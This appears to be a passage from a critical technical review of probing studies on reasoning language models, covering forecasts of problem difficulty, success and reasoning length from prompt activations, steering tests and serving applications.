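One possible source of a difficulty signal is the model's uncertainty about what to write. The usual measure is entropy, calculated from the probabilities p that the model gives to each possible next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Lee and colleagues found that the entropy of the first answer token correlated with rated difficulty at 0.60 for Qwen, 0.39 for DeepSeek and 0.18 for Llama, well below the probes' 0.82 to 0.87. After they removed what the probe could explain, entropy still correlated with difficulty at 0.37 for Qwen, but hardly at all for the other two. The probe therefore measures more than uncertainty about the next token.

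The two measures also diverged as the model wrote its answer. In a worked example, the probe gave high readings at numbers, where entropy was mostly close to zero. This is plausible, since a model can be sure of the next digit in the middle of a hard problem. But Lee and colleagues had trained the probe on the last prompt token, and there are no correct difficulty ratings for individual answer tokens, so it's unclear what those readings measure.

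### Attention heads for easy and hard problems

Lee and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce the signal. Each attention step has several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in different ways. The team silenced all but one head in the final layer, measured the remaining output along the probe's direction, and compared the hardest problems with the easiest.

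In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 gave a stronger signal for easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 gave a stronger signal for hard problems. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, heads 10 to 13 gave a stronger signal for hard problems instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear pattern apart from one head that responded to hard problems.

Next, they multiplied the output of Qwen's "easy" heads by 0.1 and that of its "hard" heads by 2. The probe's average reading for problems of difficulty 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The reverse change lowered it to 1.6. This test is nearly circular, because the team had picked these heads for their effect on the same probe.

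A later, stricter check used separate data to select the heads and to train a new probe. Its controls were randomly chosen heads and heads with activations of similar size. The table shows how far each intervention moved the new probe's reading.

| Intended change | Heads | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier | similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
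| Easier | random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder | selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder | similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder | random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

These results only partly support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the selected heads matter. For Qwen, the model whose heads are clearly described, random heads lowered the reading more than the selected ones did, and the attempt to raise it failed. For DeepSeek, the selected heads moved the reading in the intended direction both times, but heads of similar size raised it by more than twice as much. For Llama, only the change towards "easier" had a noticeable effect.

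The interventions did change how much the models wrote, though not consistently. In the original experiment, making problems register as harder shortened Qwen's answers by 3% to 15%. In the later experiment, making problems register as easier also shortened Qwen's answers, by 108 tokens on average.

### Does the model use the signal?

Steering is a more direct way to test whether a model uses a direction. Researchers add the direction to the model's activations while it writes and observe what changes. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 500 MATH problems, using the direction from their human-difficulty probe at about seven strengths between −3 ("easier") and +3 ("harder").

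Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, most of all at −3. Steering towards "harder" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

Lugoloobi and Russell's printed example suggests that steering raised accuracy by stopping a small model from getting stuck in loops, or by making it write code. Either effect would raise accuracy whether or not the model normally uses the direction to judge difficulty. Without steering, the model repeated one meaningless word until it reached the length limit. At −3, it set up the problem in Python and gave the correct answer, 64. Across the dataset, steering towards "easier" produced shorter answers and more code. They report no comparison with random directions of the same size, which might have had a similar effect, and they steered only this one model.

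Gjølbye and colleagues did include such controls, and found no specific effect. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming problems along a difficulty direction, a direction perpendicular to it and a random direction, at nine strengths each. The average reasoning length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens in every case. The relationship between a problem's difficulty and the path of the activations during reasoning didn't change systematically either.

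In another test, they edited the recorded activations to remove the directions that predicted difficulty, and the same relationship remained almost exactly as strong. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because they didn't rerun the model without those directions, and deleting three to six directions from vectors with 3,584 entries would hardly alter the overall shape of a path.

The two steering studies don't directly contradict each other, because Gjølbye and colleagues used a different model, took their direction from activations during the reasoning, and measured the reasoning's length and shape rather than accuracy. But the positive result comes from an experiment without controls, and the controlled experiment showed no sign that the model uses the direction.

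A related signal has the same problem. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to play a game of combining six numbers to reach a target. Near the end of an attempt, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The team tried three ways of finding a direction for correctness, including directly optimizing one to make right answers more likely, but none of the directions consistently improved the model's play.

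So far, there is only weak evidence that models use these directions to judge difficulty. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but to support the stronger claim, the effect would also have to be larger than that of random directions and match the change expected if the model perceived the task as harder or easier.

### Changes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked how well probes predicted the two kinds of rating as a model improved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. Accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% after 43 steps. At every step, they trained new probes for the human ratings of AMC problems and the model-derived ratings of GSM8K problems.

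The AMC probes stayed as accurate or improved. The GSM8K probes got worse in the early and middle layers, where their correlations fell by up to half. Lugoloobi and Russell then removed the trend over training from both the probe scores and the model's accuracy. Training steps with a better AMC probe still tended to have higher model accuracy (slope +6.66, p < 0.001), but steps with a better GSM8K probe tended to have slightly lower model accuracy (−0.63, p = 0.022).

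Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens a stable representation of human difficulty and overwrites a noisy one of model difficulty. But all the measurements come from a single training run, and neighbouring steps produce nearly identical models, so the p-values overstate the evidence. There may also be a less interesting explanation, because the GSM8K ratings describe a fixed group of older models. As Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, its pattern of failures may have moved away from theirs. Probes for its current success rate could have stayed just as accurate, but Lugoloobi and Russell did not train any.

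## Does the forecast get worse when the model reasons for longer?

The forecast probably does get worse, but by less than the best-known figures suggest. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that when GPT-OSS-20B moves from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rises from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probe's average AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64. About four-fifths of that fall comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The AMC contest problems provide better evidence of a decline, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.69. But a classifier given only the wording of those problems gets worse in the same proportion, so the most likely cause is that the model fails different problems, not that its activations change.

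### The average, dataset by dataset

The two accuracy figures are for MATH alone, while the AUROC is an equal-weight average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. All scores below are for majority-of-5 success.

| Test set | Failures (low / medium / high) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 670 / 430 / 400 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 132 / 88 / 74 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
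| AIME 2025 | 18 / 5 / 2 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of all three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Average without AIME | | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The score does not decline on MATH, by far the largest of the three datasets. On GSM8K it falls by 0.087, more than chance in the test set would easily explain, but it is lowest at medium effort.

The AIME score of 0.375 is worse than guessing, but it comes from only 56 pairs, of which the probe ranked 21 correctly. Random scores would do that badly or worse about 30% of the time. The probe also had little to learn from, because at high effort the model solved 96% of the older AIME problems, so the 598 used for training included only about 22 failures.

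The decline in the average disappears if the AIME-trained probe's scores are replaced with those of a probe trained on MATH problems. The MATH-trained probe scored 0.611 on AIME 2025 at low effort and 0.679 at high effort, which makes the average 0.74 at both settings.

### The non-linear probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. At high effort it averaged 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. They suggest that longer reasoning leaves the success signal in the activations but makes it less linear.

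| Test set, high effort | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The network does worse than the linear probe on both of the larger test sets. Its whole advantage comes from ranking 27 more of the 56 AIME pairs correctly. Without AIME, the network's average falls from 0.80 at low effort to 0.72 at high effort, a bigger drop than the linear probe's.

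The neural network probe does no better at predicting success rates on AMC, where its Spearman correlation falls from 0.44 to 0.11 while the linear probe's falls from 0.58 to 0.40. For majority success on AMC, the paper reports the two probes as having identical scores at each of the three settings, which looks like a copying error. A network might still find non-linear information with more training data, but these results give no reason to expect it.

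### A decline on AMC problems

AMC is a much better test than AIME, with 2,975 test problems and about 485 failures even at high effort.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60.3% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
| Probe AUROC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| TF-IDF AUROC | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.625 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so a fall of 0.10 is far too large to be luck in the test set.

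The fall in the success-rate correlation, from 0.58 to 0.40, is weaker evidence than it looks. As a model improves, more problems tie at a success rate of 1, which lowers the highest correlation a probe can reach. For a model that always solves a share s of the problems and never solves the rest, that limit is

√(3s(1 − s))

Based on the shares in the table, this limit is 0.85 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort, so the probe's correlation is 68% of the maximum at low effort and 63% at high effort. The limits are approximate because real success rates aren't all 0 or 1, but ties could account for most of the fall in correlation. Ties don't affect the AUROC in this way.

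On LiveCodeBench coding problems, more reasoning effort barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy or the probe's AUROC. The model solved 77% of the problems at low and medium effort and 79% at high effort, and the AUROC was 0.71 at low, 0.67 at medium and 0.69 at high effort. If longer reasoning by itself made the forecast worse, it should have done so here too.

### Fewer failures, and odder ones

The TF-IDF scores are the best clue to why the probe's lead over guessing shrinks on AMC. The TF-IDF classifier gets the same words at every effort setting and uses no activations, so only the labels can explain its decline. Its lead over guessing falls from 0.192 to 0.125 and the probe's falls from 0.293 to 0.191, a loss of 35% in both cases.

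Probes trained on the same AMC problems to predict how hard humans find them do almost equally well at all three settings, so the activations still support other predictions.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A model attempts 40 hard problems and 60 easy ones. At low effort it fails 36 of the hard problems and 4 of the easy ones, so a score that only separates hard from easy has an AUROC of 0.92. At high effort it fails only 8 of the hard problems but still fails 4 of the easy ones. The score contains the same information as before, but its AUROC falls to 0.65 because the extra reasoning has removed most of the failures that were easy to predict.

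Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation between the difficulty that the success probe predicts and human difficulty falls from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

The forecast may also get worse because the training data contains too few failures. If the model failed the 640 AMC training problems as often as the test problems, the training set had about 254 failures at low effort and 104 at high effort. On MATH, where the forecast held up, there were still around 480 at high effort. A shortage would also hurt the TF-IDF classifier, so we can't tell from the matching declines whether the remaining failures are more unusual or just too few.

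*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the study whose early-token probe Bulut rebuilt, attributes another decline in accuracy to a changing mix of problems. David's probe became less accurate as it read later tokens, but longer answers came mostly from harder problems. Within the easy and hard groups, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant.

Bulut instead links the effort result to information about the problem fading as a model writes. This fading can't be the direct cause, because at every effort setting Lugoloobi and colleagues read the activations before the model had written anything.

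### Four versions of one model

Reasoning models also seem harder to forecast in the comparison of four Qwen2.5-7B variants. The reasoning variant learned by imitating solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Version | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.769 | 0.666 | not reported |
| Instruction-following | 0.838 | 0.777 | 0.728 |
| Maths | 0.846 | 0.767 | 0.679 |
| Reasoning | 0.739 | 0.640 | 0.701 |

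The reasoning version scores lowest on both large test sets. But the base version, which has had no training in long reasoning, scores only about 0.03 higher.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B further weaken the case that long reasoning makes the forecast worse. At medium effort, the model solves 91.4% of the MATH problems, the same share as the DeepSeek model, and its probe scores 0.842. Both models reason before answering and fail about 430 problems, so neither long reasoning nor a small number of failures can explain the 0.10 difference between their probes' scores.

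### Does the reasoning decide the outcome?

Another possible cause is that when the model reasons for longer, the outcome depends more on what happens after the prompt. The model has more chances to make mistakes and correct them, and the probe makes its forecast before any of this happens.

Some of what determines success emerges during reasoning. *HSRM* (2026) describes a system that reads a model's activations to choose the best of several answers. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, activations taken after the reasoning had ended distinguished right from wrong answers to the same MATH problem with an AUROC of 0.884. Including activations from the reasoning lowered this to 0.672, apparently because they reflect temporary wrong turns as well as the final result. A prompt probe would score exactly 0.5 on this test because it gives every answer to the same problem the same score. The result doesn't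 show how many problems a model solves on some attempts but not others, or whether that number rises with reasoning effort.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence in words, which is a different method from probing. On maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.681, while versions trained to state it only after reasoning reached 0.753 to 0.793. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.508 before reasoning and 0.787 to 0.811 after.

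The larger model stated almost the same confidence for every problem, so the 0.508 is not strong evidence that it can't predict its own success. Finlay and colleagues found that, in their own method, confidence stated before reasoning can collapse to a few values because its training signal is weak. The larger model may have had information about its chances that its training didn't teach it to express.

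Other outcomes are predictable before a model starts reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. On two benchmarks, the AUROC for both models was above 0.90 at the end of the prompt, dipped early in the reasoning, and was close to 1 by its end.

The early signal also appears to influence the decision. Adding the tool-call direction to GLM-Z1-9B's activations made it call a tool in up to 79% of cases where it otherwise wouldn't have, while a direction from an unrelated task changed no decisions. Long reasoning therefore doesn't make every outcome unpredictable. But the decision to call a tool depends heavily on whether the prompt offers a suitable one, which a model can check without solving anything.

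*Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a TF-IDF text baseline on a similar decision, whether a model should intervene. The probes beat the baseline only modestly before the model reasoned, but by a wide margin afterwards. This suggests that the decision took shape during the reasoning, and that much of the early forecast came from the wording of the prompt.

For ordinary step-by-step answers, Afzal and colleagues found that using intermediate steps didn't always improve a probe's forecast over using the prompt alone. But their Llama and Mistral models wrote at most 512 tokens, which leaves far less room to change approach than GPT-OSS-20B's high-effort reasoning does.

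None of these studies repeats the effort comparison on another model. Varshney and colleagues (2026) tested larger reasoning models, but only at their highest effort. Prompt forecasts scored well there, but the tests don't show whether they would do better at low effort. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) studied methods for deciding whether a model should reason. Its probe had the best AUROC (0.722) on AIME 2025 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it did not keep this lead with a 7-billion-parameter model or on other datasets.

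### Telling the explanations apart

To test why the probe's score falls as effort rises, researchers could sample every AMC problem 50 times at low, medium and high effort and use Bulut's method to estimate the ceiling on prompt forecasts at each setting. If the ceiling also fell, chance during the reasoning would be a good explanation. If it stayed high, the prompt would still largely determine success, and the probe would be missing relevant information.

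Bulut found a ceiling of 0.981 for the DeepSeek model, so a model can reason at length and still have very consistent results. Nobody has published the ceiling for GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings, but the five answers per problem that Lugoloobi and colleagues already have would allow a rough estimate.

If the ceiling did stay high, the next step would be to train the probes on the same number of failures at every setting. If the decline then vanished, a shortage of examples would have caused it. If it remained, a further test could forecast high-effort success from the low-effort activations. Better forecasts than those from the high-effort activations would mean that the higher setting had made the information harder to read. If both did equally badly, the remaining failures would more likely depend on something the model hasn't computed by the end of the prompt.

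## Can the length of the reasoning be forecast from the prompt?

The length of a model's reasoning can largely be forecast from the prompt. On competition maths, linear probes on the prompt activations predict how many tokens a model will write while reasoning, with correlations above 0.8. The wording of the problem also predicts length to some extent, but activations usually do better than text alone. The main limit is that the same prompt can lead to answers of very different lengths, partly because the first word of the reasoning affects how long the rest will be. A forecast of long reasoning also doesn't mean that the model will fail.

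### A probe for reasoning length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B and four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The five models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team had each model solve MATH problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and counted the reasoning tokens. They then trained a probe to predict this count from the activation vector at the last prompt token, which is the tag that opens the reasoning. They used 90% of the problems for training and the rest for testing.

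The probe was a Lasso regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize

sum of (y − w·h − b)² + α × sum of |w|

Here y is the number of reasoning tokens and h is the activation vector. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, unlike the one in ridge regression, so the probe uses only some of the activations.

The correlation between predicted and actual length was higher in later layers and exceeded 0.8 in all five models. It was 0.84 for one of the DeepSeek models, so the probe accounted for about 70% of the variation in length. For a sixth model, based on Llama instead of Qwen, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.85 in layers 25 to 30.

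Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. The correlation alone can't establish this, because they report no text baseline to rule out shortcuts. Xu and colleagues point out a clear shortcut in their digit-counting task, where the length of the reasoning is typically proportional to the length of the input.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) does include a text baseline, but it tests ordinary chat models, whose answers are much shorter. The table shows each predictor's average error in predicting the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to GSM8K problems.

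| Predictor | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Always the median length | 58.7 |
| Prompt length and TF-IDF | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the last prompt token | 42.3 |

The text features provide half of the probe's improvement over the median baseline. Across three models and five natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the baseline's, so the activations always helped, but sometimes only slightly.

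### Steering the length

Sheng and colleagues also looked for a direction that controls reasoning length. They averaged the activations at each of MATH's five difficulty levels, then subtracted the level 1 average from the other four. The four resulting vectors point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Their magnitudes grow with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens the models use.

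Subtracting the same average from each of the other four makes the vectors somewhat similar in any case. If the five averages were all equally far apart, the similarity would be 0.5. A value of 0.99 is much higher, so the averages lie nearly on a line. But the vectors come from human difficulty levels, not reasoning lengths, so they could represent difficulty, length or both.

To test the effect on length, the team averaged the four vectors, multiplied the average by λ (between −0.2 and 0.2), and added the result to the activations at every layer and position. The table shows the results for four of the models on GPQA-diamond science questions.

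| Model | Tokens at λ = −0.2 | Tokens at 0 | Tokens at +0.2 | Accuracy at −0.2 | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 6% | 34% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, 14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15% | 51% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, 32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48% | 61% | 56% |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning of all four models. Adding it lengthened the reasoning of three but shortened the 14B model's. Strong steering seems to do more than shorten the reasoning. At λ = −0.2, the DeepSeek models scored only 6% to 17% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, so they were probably failing to give usable answers.

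Mild steering towards longer reasoning sometimes raised accuracy. The 7B model improved from 50.4% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, but that is only 11 more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each).

Sheng and colleagues don't report steering along random directions, so it's unclear how much of the shortening is specific to their vector. When Gjølbye and colleagues steered the same 7B model on programming problems, no direction, random or not, changed the length much. On another set of programming problems, Sheng and colleagues cut this model's output from 8,964 tokens to 1,905. The two teams used different directions, and one may have steered much more strongly than the other, but nobody has tested which difference matters.

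### The end-of-thinking token

A reasoning model stops reasoning and begins its final answer when it samples a special token. Sheng and colleagues propose that their vector controls the length of the reasoning through this token. Steering towards shorter reasoning raised the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and steering towards longer reasoning lowered it. Steering changed this logit much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response.

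They then multiplied the logit directly, without changing the activations. With a factor of 0.8, the models reasoned for far too long and solved almost no problems. With a factor of 2, four of the five models barely changed. The 7B model's reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its final answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and its accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 92% to 56%.

Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the change in the logit is a result of planning rather than a cause of it. The test is too crude to settle that, because doubling a logit raises it if it is positive but lowers it if it is negative. The intervention can therefore have opposite effects at different points in the same answer. Adding a constant would be a better test.

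### Spotting overthinking in advance

A reasoning model can also write thousands of tokens about an easy question. To test whether a probe could detect this in advance, Sheng and colleagues altered 100 general questions with a known attack that makes models reason for longer without making their answers worse. The probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered questions than for the originals.

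This is a fairly easy test because the attack changes the prompt, so a text classifier might detect it too. Overthinking also means reasoning for longer than a question requires, while the probe predicts only how long the reasoning will be. It would forecast long reasoning both for an easy question that a model overthinks and for a hard one that needs the time. Distinguishing the two cases would require also predicting whether the model would still succeed with less reasoning.

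### Length forecasts for servers

Length forecasts are useful to companies that run language models. A server handles many requests at once, and a long answer takes up memory and can delay the short ones queued behind it.

*OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a length predictor on top of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. The draft model receives the main model's activations from an early, a middle and a late layer. A small network then predicts the logarithm of the remaining length from the draft model's activations. The idea is that a draft model learns to predict several tokens ahead, so its activations may contain more information about when the text will end.

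OUTLETS can forecast the length once, from the prompt alone, or update the forecast as the model writes. The table gives the average error of the prompt-only forecasts, in tokens. The baselines are a small network that takes the main model's activations as input, the text model BERT, and the estimate the main model gives when prompted for one.

| Model | Requests | Average length | OUTLETS | Activation network | BERT | Own estimate |
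|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ShareGPT | 356 | 81 | 85 | 133 | 283 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 250 | 46 | 47 | 103 | 285 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LMSYS | 258 | 71 | 92 | 127 | 179 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ShareGPT | 1,054 | 187 | 211 | 262 | 936 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alpaca | 726 | 172 | 189 | 200 | 656 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LMSYS | 792 | 167 | 189 | 224 | 800 |

OUTLETS had the lowest error in every case, and both activation methods beat BERT. But their lead over BERT was much smaller for Qwen3, the only reasoning model tested. BERT's error was 37% to 120% higher than the activation network's for Llama, but only 6% to 24% higher for Qwen3. The team discarded every answer longer than 2,048 tokens, so the results don't cover long reasoning, for which forecasts are most useful.

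The forecasts were still good enough to help a busy server. When the server used the prompt-only version to balance the load and put short requests first, 99% of short requests finished within 39.0 seconds, down from 59.8.

In *Fuel Gauge*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) forecast the length of the reasoning while it is under way, both for text models and for multimodal models, which also accept images or video. A network with about 82,000 parameters reads the eight most recent vectors from one middle layer and estimates the share of the reasoning still to come, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The method then fits a straight line to all the estimates so far and extends it to zero. If the estimates have fallen from 1 to 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, the line reaches zero at 5,000. The method can't forecast length from the prompt alone, because before the first token there is only one point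 and the line has no slope.

The error measure is the total error divided by the total true length, over every step of the reasoning, so always predicting zero would score 1.

| Test | Model | Fuel Gauge | Network predicting length directly | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (text) | Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| MathVision (images) | Qwen3VL-4B | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| LongVideoBench, 15 to 60 s (video) | Qwen3VL-4B | 0.46 | 5.88 | 4.89 |

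The baseline's errors on video are huge because it apparently uses the average reasoning length from the training data, which consisted of image questions with much longer reasoning. An average from the video questions themselves would have been a much stronger baseline. Fuel Gauge's advantage on text and images is more convincing.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that the prompt determines the length of the reasoning, because models reason longer on questions they get wrong more often. Fuel Gauge's accuracy can't confirm this, since the method relies on reasoning the model has already written.

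The main application of length forecasts is reserving memory. With them, Qwen3-8B needed about 40 memory allocations per answer on GPQA-diamond instead of 533. However, the standard method reserves space for only 16 tokens at a time, so larger fixed blocks would also reduce the number of allocations.

### The effect of the first word

The length depends partly on the first token of the reasoning, which the model hasn't yet chosen when it finishes reading the prompt. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three DeepSeek models that almost always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". On GSM8K, reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" is much longer on average. The difference remained when the team forced the model to start its reasoning on each problem with each of the four words, so it isn't only because harder problems lead to certain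 openings.

A different first word may change the length of the reasoning by leading to different sentences. To test this, Liu and colleagues took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced that word, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens the model then wrote.

| Dataset | Model | Original word | "To" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
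| GSM8K | Qwen-based, 1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-based, 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| GSM8K | Llama-based, 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |
| MATH | Qwen-based, 1.5B | 3,343 | 1,968 | 2,234 |
| MATH | Qwen-based, 7B | 2,796 | 2,278 | 1,859 |
| MATH | Llama-based, 8B | 3,101 | 2,368 | 2,339 |

Changing one word 200 tokens back cut the remaining reasoning on GSM8K by about half or more and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. The reverse change made reasoning longer. For code, the cut was only 5% to 13%.

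The first word continues to affect later text through attention. Replacing it hardly changed next-token probabilities at most positions, but changed them considerably at a few. Blocking attention to the first word at those few positions reduced the difference in length between reasoning that started with "Okay" and reasoning that started with "First" by 51% to 96%.

Suppose a model starts a problem with "Okay" 60% of the time and then reasons for 1,000 tokens, and otherwise starts with "First" and reasons for 400. From the prompt alone, the forecast with the lowest average error is 1,000 tokens. It is 600 tokens too high in 40% of cases, so the average error is 240 tokens. A forecast made after the first word appears has no error. The prompt still determines the probability of each opening, so if the model always opens a problem the same way, waiting for the first word doesn't improve the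 forecast.

Sheng and colleagues' steering vector may shorten the reasoning partly by changing how it opens, although they did not test this. Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered the score of "Alright" by 0.20, but lowered the scores of "Hmm", "Oh" and "Wait" by only about 0.0001 or less.

### How much does length vary for one prompt?

Answers to the same prompt vary in length, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. If the error is the average number of tokens by which a forecast misses, the best possible forecast is the median length for that prompt. Suppose a prompt leads to answers of 600, 800, 900, 1,500 or 3,000 tokens with equal probability. A forecast of 900 still misses by 620 tokens on average, mostly because of the 3,000-token answer.

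Merzouk and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling ten answers to each GSM8K test problem from Llama-3.1-8B. Each answer's length differed from the median length of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. Predicting the same median length for every problem gave an average error of 58.7 tokens, and the probe reduced this to 42.3, which is 69% of the possible improvement.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Answers to the same prompt typically varied by 11% to 18% of their median length, depending on the task and model. In six example prompts, the longest answer was two to four times the median. Their best predictor, a small network applied to the last prompt token, missed Qwen's median length by 30 tokens on maths and 114 on chat. Individual answers varied around the median by 33 tokens on maths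 and 56 on chat, so on chat the predictor failed to capture much of the variation in length that depends on the prompt.

These limits apply to short answers from ordinary models. The variation is probably larger for longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to change course, and the first-word effect also suggests this. Sheng and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, which would be enough to estimate the limit for their models.

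The length of the reasoning can remain undetermined even when the model is well into it. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) had three models continue the same partial reasoning several times and found that the continuations differed in length. Linear probes correctly identified which tenth of the reasoning a token came from only 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and did worse on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens.

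Merzouk and colleagues found that probes can detect some of these changes. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", the probes' estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, while at comparable tokens it fell by about 1. The probes may be reacting only to the word "Wait", but in 13 of 20 tests, estimates from activations during the answer were more accurate, by more than a token, than subtracting the tokens already written from the forecast made at the prompt.

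### Longer reasoning and failure

Across different problems, longer reasoning often goes with failure. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers per problem from two small reasoning models, DeepSeek's 1.5B model and DeepScaleR-1.5B. On MATH, wrong answers averaged 6,521 tokens for the DeepSeek model and 6,106 for DeepScaleR, while right answers averaged 2,907 and 2,460. The limit of about 8,000 tokens probably accounts for part of the gap, because it cuts off the longest answers.

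But length didn't rise consistently with difficulty. Both models wrote 800 to 900 fewer tokens on problems that neither ever solved than on problems that only DeepScaleR solved at least once. They wrote even fewer on problems that only the DeepSeek model solved. Su and colleagues suggest that models sometimes fail to detect that a problem is too hard for them, or lack the knowledge to continue.

Among ten attempts at the same problem, the shorter answers tended to be better. When the ten were ranked by length, the most accurate was always among the four shortest, and the shortest was right in over 60% of cases. A forecast made from the prompt is the same for all ten attempts, so it can't use this pattern.

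Output length is less closely tied to failure in a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the length of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs on AMC problems with human difficulty ratings and with the model's success. Longer outputs went with harder problems and lower success at all three effort settings, and both trends grew stronger with more effort. They conclude that length follows human difficulty more closely than the model's chance of failure, because the model writes more on problems that people find hard even when it solves them reliably.

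This is partly because the model solves 84% of the AMC problems at high effort, so most of them have the same outcome while the length of its reasoning still varies widely. The team's graph also averages over groups of problems, which hides how much individual problems differ. Still, a system that treated a forecast of long reasoning as a warning of failure would send a more expensive model many problems that GPT-OSS-20B could have solved.

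## Can a probe tell whether a model will follow an instruction?

A probe can partly predict whether a model will follow an instruction, but apparently only if it was trained on that type of instruction. In the main study, probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on new types. Part of the higher score may come from recognizing the type of instruction. A more recent study found no signal before the response begins, but it tested responses from a fixed collection, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

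### Five instructions and a hundred tasks

Following an instruction is different from doing a task well. A model can write an excellent cover letter and still break an instruction by using a word the user had forbidden. Researchers usually study instructions that a program can check, such as a word count, a required keyword or a format. The best-known benchmark of this kind is IFEval.

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Juyeon Heo and colleagues at Apple built a simpler version. They combined five checkable instruction types, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks to make 500 prompts. Four models, all now old, answered the prompts, and the team trained linear probes to separate the prompts where the model had complied from those where it hadn't. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) describes the result as an "instruction-following dimension",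 a direction in the activations that predicts compliance.

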